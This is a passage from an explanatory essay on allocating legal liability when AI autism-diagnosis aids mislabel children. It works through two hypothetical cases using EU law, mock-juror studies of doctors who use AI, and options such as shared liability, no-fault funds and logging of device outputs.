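It is less clear that the directive covers what Ana lost. It compensates for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but doesn't list two years of missed support. Her parents could point to an anxiety disorder that developed in the meantime, or argue, as in *Phelps*, that the lost development is itself an injury. A bill for private therapy alone would probably not be enough to support a claim.

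Families have three years to claim after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The final deadline is normally ten years after the product entered the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

The directive doesn't change the law on careless doctors. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Sam's family could therefore use the new presumptions against the company but not against his paediatrician, even though the paediatrician's mistake is easier to see.

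### What has reached the courts

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe a prominent 2023 American class action over payment for care. The families of patients who had died allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that doctors had approved. They also allege that the company knew 90% of its denials were wrong and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide.

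That case doesn't concern developmental assessment, and there is no well-known case about an AI label in that field. There may be disputes that never became public, because most malpractice claims settle privately.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Because there are so few public cases, researchers have asked ordinary people to judge hypothetical ones. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 American adults and gave each of them one of four stories about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or five times as much. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every story. Participants rated from 1 to 7 to what extent a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

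Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026) and added German participants, including doctors of the kind who advise German courts.

| AI advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
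| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

Every group rated the doctor who rejected standard advice lowest. But the American penalty shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7, and most of the averages are well above the midpoint, so people were fairly forgiving. The comparison with autism is loose because a diagnosis has no equivalent of a standard dose.

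A radiology experiment is more relevant here because it concerns a missed diagnosis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical lawsuits, including one against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

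Participants were more lenient toward the doctor when they knew that the AI makes mistakes. When the AI also missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third among participants told how often the AI's negative results are wrong. At Ana's trial, the device's published error rate might help her doctor, though a juror could equally ask why a doctor who knew that rate relied on the result.

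The pattern gives doctors a reason to agree with the software. If Ana's doctor accepts a wrong label, jurors can partly blame the device, but if the doctor rejects a right one, the device's output can be used as evidence against them. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists face pressure not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result. In autism assessment, the same pressure could make a doctor's confirmation of the label a formality.

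The same team then varied when the radiologist looked at the scan. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Among the 142 participants told that the radiologist looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 106 (75%) sided with the patient. Among the 140 told that the radiologist had also looked beforehand, 74 (53%) did.

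In experiments on doctors' accuracy, judging a case before seeing the AI's label didn't reliably help them catch errors. Judging first may therefore impress a jury though it does little for patients. It wouldn't help Ana's doctor, whose first note shows that the label replaced a correct suspicion.

Jurors may also blame the software and then have to reassign that blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 Americans stories about harm from generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a dangerous weight-loss plan. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. After learning that the law doesn't allow this, they divided the fault again among the company, the user and the victim. Blame moved from the AI to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on the calculation.

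A doctor uses the diagnosis aid, but a parent has often supplied the answers. Jurors might blame Sam's mother for ticking "rarely" on the app's question about whether he responds to his name. None of these experiments involved a child's behaviour, and the participants didn't deliberate together or hear opposing experts, so the percentages are a poor forecast of a real trial.

### The doctor who signs

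The best argument for holding the doctor responsible is that only the doctor meets the child, knows the history, can order a language test and has the power to reject the label. Liability gives the doctor a reason to use that power. It also gives the family one obvious person to claim against, who is usually insured.

The main objection is that the doctor takes the blame for errors nobody could expect them to catch. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, use the term "liability sponge" for this. They imagine a clinic that buys an accurate system, tells its doctors only to check the output, and then gives them more patients because checking is quick. The doctors soon accept almost everything, but each is still formally in charge. Experiments in which clinicians missed planted errors support this objection.

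Defenders of doctors' liability reply that if everyone is partly responsible, nobody will be careful. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested something close to this with 96 licensed doctors in China. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from ChatGPT, and could change any diagnosis that differed from it. One group read that they bore full responsibility, and another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. Doctors in a third group were reminded of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed, and a control group got no such instructions.

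| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No instructions | 59% |
| Doctor fully responsible | 60% |
| Shared equally with developers | 50% |
| Reminder when doctor and AI disagree | 72% |

The results give both sides some support. Doctors told they had full responsibility were no more accurate than doctors given no instructions, which suggests that the threat of blame doesn't help people see errors. But when doctors shared responsibility, accuracy dropped from 59% to 50%, and their confidence matched their accuracy less well. With only 24 doctors in each group, the drop in accuracy could be due to chance, and none of the doctors faced a real lawsuit.

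The reminder worked best, but it is a change to the screen that a service could adopt under any liability rule. It would have prompted Ana's doctor, who disagreed with the device at first. Sam's doctor agreed with the device from the start, so might never have seen a reminder.

### The developer

The developer chose the training data and the cut-offs, knows the error rates best, and can correct a fault for every future child. It can also spread the cost of errors across all its customers, whereas a doctor may take years to pay for one mistake.

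The American Medical Association (AMA) similarly holds that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. Under its policy, developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure against it. An organisation should be liable if it requires doctors to use a system and so prevents them from reducing the risk. The AMA also wants doctors' own liability to stay within existing malpractice law. It represents doctors and so has an interest in limiting their liability, but the principle of holding the party best placed to prevent harm liable is sound. That principle is harder to apply to a device like Canvas Dx, because the doctor is well placed to prevent some errors and the company others.

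If developers were liable for every wrong label, and one wrong label in ten led to a $50,000 payment, a device that mislabels 16 of every 100 children would cost an extra $800 per test, and one that mislabels four would cost an extra $200. Companies would have a strong reason to improve their software, but also to return "indeterminate" more often, which would send more families back to the waiting list. Doctors might also check labels less carefully if they had nothing at stake.

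### The clinic

The clinic decides which tool to buy, how long appointments last, who confirms labels and what happens after a negative result. In the overloaded clinic that Giorgetti and colleagues imagine, the manager who increased the caseload did more to cause the errors than any individual doctor. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites a related argument that institutions should be the main overseers of AI, because individuals often can't do what oversight policies expect of them.

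Employers are already liable for their employees' negligence in most legal systems, as the council was in *Phelps*. A clinic can also become liable for the product. According to Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?*, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can count as its manufacturer under the EU directive. A clinic that changed the cut-offs itself to get fewer "indeterminate" results would be taking that risk.

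The public seems willing to blame hospitals. In two studies from the University of Cambridge, people held hospitals more responsible for harm that involved AI than for harm that involved only a human doctor. The difference was smaller when the doctor had worked actively with the AI. The weakness of holding providers responsible is that a rural practice with two doctors can't test an algorithm and might stop offering the device.

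### Sharing the cost

A court can divide the fault. Suppose it values Sam's loss at $100,000 and finds the company 50% at fault, the clinic 30% and the doctor 20%. Under several liability, each pays only its own share, so if the company is bankrupt, Sam gets $50,000. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the full $100,000 from any of them, and whoever pays has to recover the others' shares from them.

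Joint and several liability protects the child better, which matters when the developer is a start-up. But it can leave an insured doctor who was 20% at fault paying everyone's share of the damages. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying it only to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

### Compensation without fault

A fund, perhaps financed by a levy on each test, could pay families without proof of carelessness or a defect. New Zealand has compensated people for many medical injuries this way for decades. Berz suggests that such schemes might suit particular areas of medicine where opaque software makes it impractical to work out who was responsible. Families would get help sooner, and doctors would have less reason to hide mistakes.

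The drawback is that neither doctors nor companies would bear the cost of their own errors, unless the levy rose for less accurate devices. The fund would still have to decide whether a label was wrong. In Ana's case, a panel would have to work out whether specialists would have diagnosed her at three.

The two cases come out differently under each arrangement:

| Who answers | Ana, wrongly labelled negative | Sam, wrongly labelled autistic |
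|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Probably liable for dropping a suspicion without checking it | Probably liable for not arranging a language assessment |
| Developer, if the device was defective | Liable only if the miss came from a fault and not from the published error rate | The same, and the company will say the doctor should have tested his language |
| Developer, for every wrong label | Liable | Liable |
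| Clinic | Liable if it discharged children after a negative label without follow-up | Liable if it allowed too little time or gave no access to a speech therapist |
| Shared | Mostly the doctor, with the clinic or company if either contributed | Mostly the doctor and clinic, unless the company hid errors with language disorders |
| No-fault fund | Pays if a panel agrees that she was recognisably autistic at three and lost support | Pays if a panel agrees that the label was wrong and delayed his speech therapy |

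Sharing responsibility seems the fairest of these for a diagnosis aid, provided that each party answers for what it could control. Both doctors could have used ordinary skills to look further, but they had no way to discover that a new version missed more girls, and they would have risked their jobs by refusing a caseload that left ten minutes per child. Whoever pays, a medical board could still discipline Sam's doctor for skipping the language assessment.

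### When no doctor reviewed the label

If Ana's negative label had taken effect automatically, there would be no doctor to blame. Her family could claim against the developer for a defective product, or against the clinic for letting such a label stand. The published error rate would also be a weaker excuse for the mistake, since nobody was there to catch the expected errors.

The AMA's position that the developer should pay has some commercial precedent. The company behind IDx-DR, the autonomous eye-screening system, accepted liability for its software's results and took out malpractice insurance. No developer has yet had to accept liability for autism labels, and at EarliPoint's error rate it would be expensive. Requiring it would be a useful test of any company that wanted its labels used on their own, because an insurer would examine the accuracy figures closely before setting a price.

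### The records that would decide both cases

Without good records, each party can plausibly blame another. The company can say the doctor ignored its warnings, and the doctor can say the output looked conclusive. Recording a few facts on the day of the assessment would settle much of this.

| Record | What it could show for Ana | What it could show for Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and cut-offs | Whether an earlier version would have returned "indeterminate" | Whether this version had a known problem with language disorders |
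| Parent's answers, videos and analyst's ratings | Whether someone missed her lack of pointing | Whether someone mistook poor understanding for ignoring his name |
| Exact output, score and warnings | Whether the score was close to the cut-off | Whether the report mentioned other explanations |
| Doctor's opinion before the label | That the doctor suspected autism | Whether the doctor had considered a language disorder |
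| Reasons for the final decision | Why the suspicion disappeared | Why the doctor didn't arrange a language assessment |
| Time and length of the review | Whether the doctor read the report before reassuring her parents | Whether the clinic allowed time for a real review |

A doctor who opened the report for only 20 seconds may have been careless, or may have just spent 45 minutes with the child. The appointment schedule and the notes would help a court tell which was the case.

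Missing records can count against whoever should have kept them. Berz describes *Keefe* (2010), in which the court viewed a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise measurements. In *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), the judge refused to draw a similar conclusion from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. A clear duty to log AI outputs would therefore help families as well as careful doctors.

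The EU's AI Act will require clinics to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That is too short for these cases, since Ana's error was discovered after two years and Sam's after 18 months. English hospitals normally keep children's medical records until at least the patient's 25th birthday, so the simplest solution is to store the device's log in the medical record. The company should also keep every old version of its software working, so that experts can rerun a child's answers through the version originally used.

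*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes emergency-medicine software that logs each question it considers, the patient information it uses, the probability of every option and the rule it applies. The researchers tested it on 546 hospital admissions. In four cases it gave a wrong answer with high confidence, and they traced each error to a single imaging report. They could also remove one result and rerun the case to see whether the diagnosis changed.

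An expert in Sam's case could likewise change his mother's answer about his name. If the label changes, the error probably began with Sam not understanding what people were saying to him. If the label stays positive, the expert can change the other answers one at a time until it turns negative.
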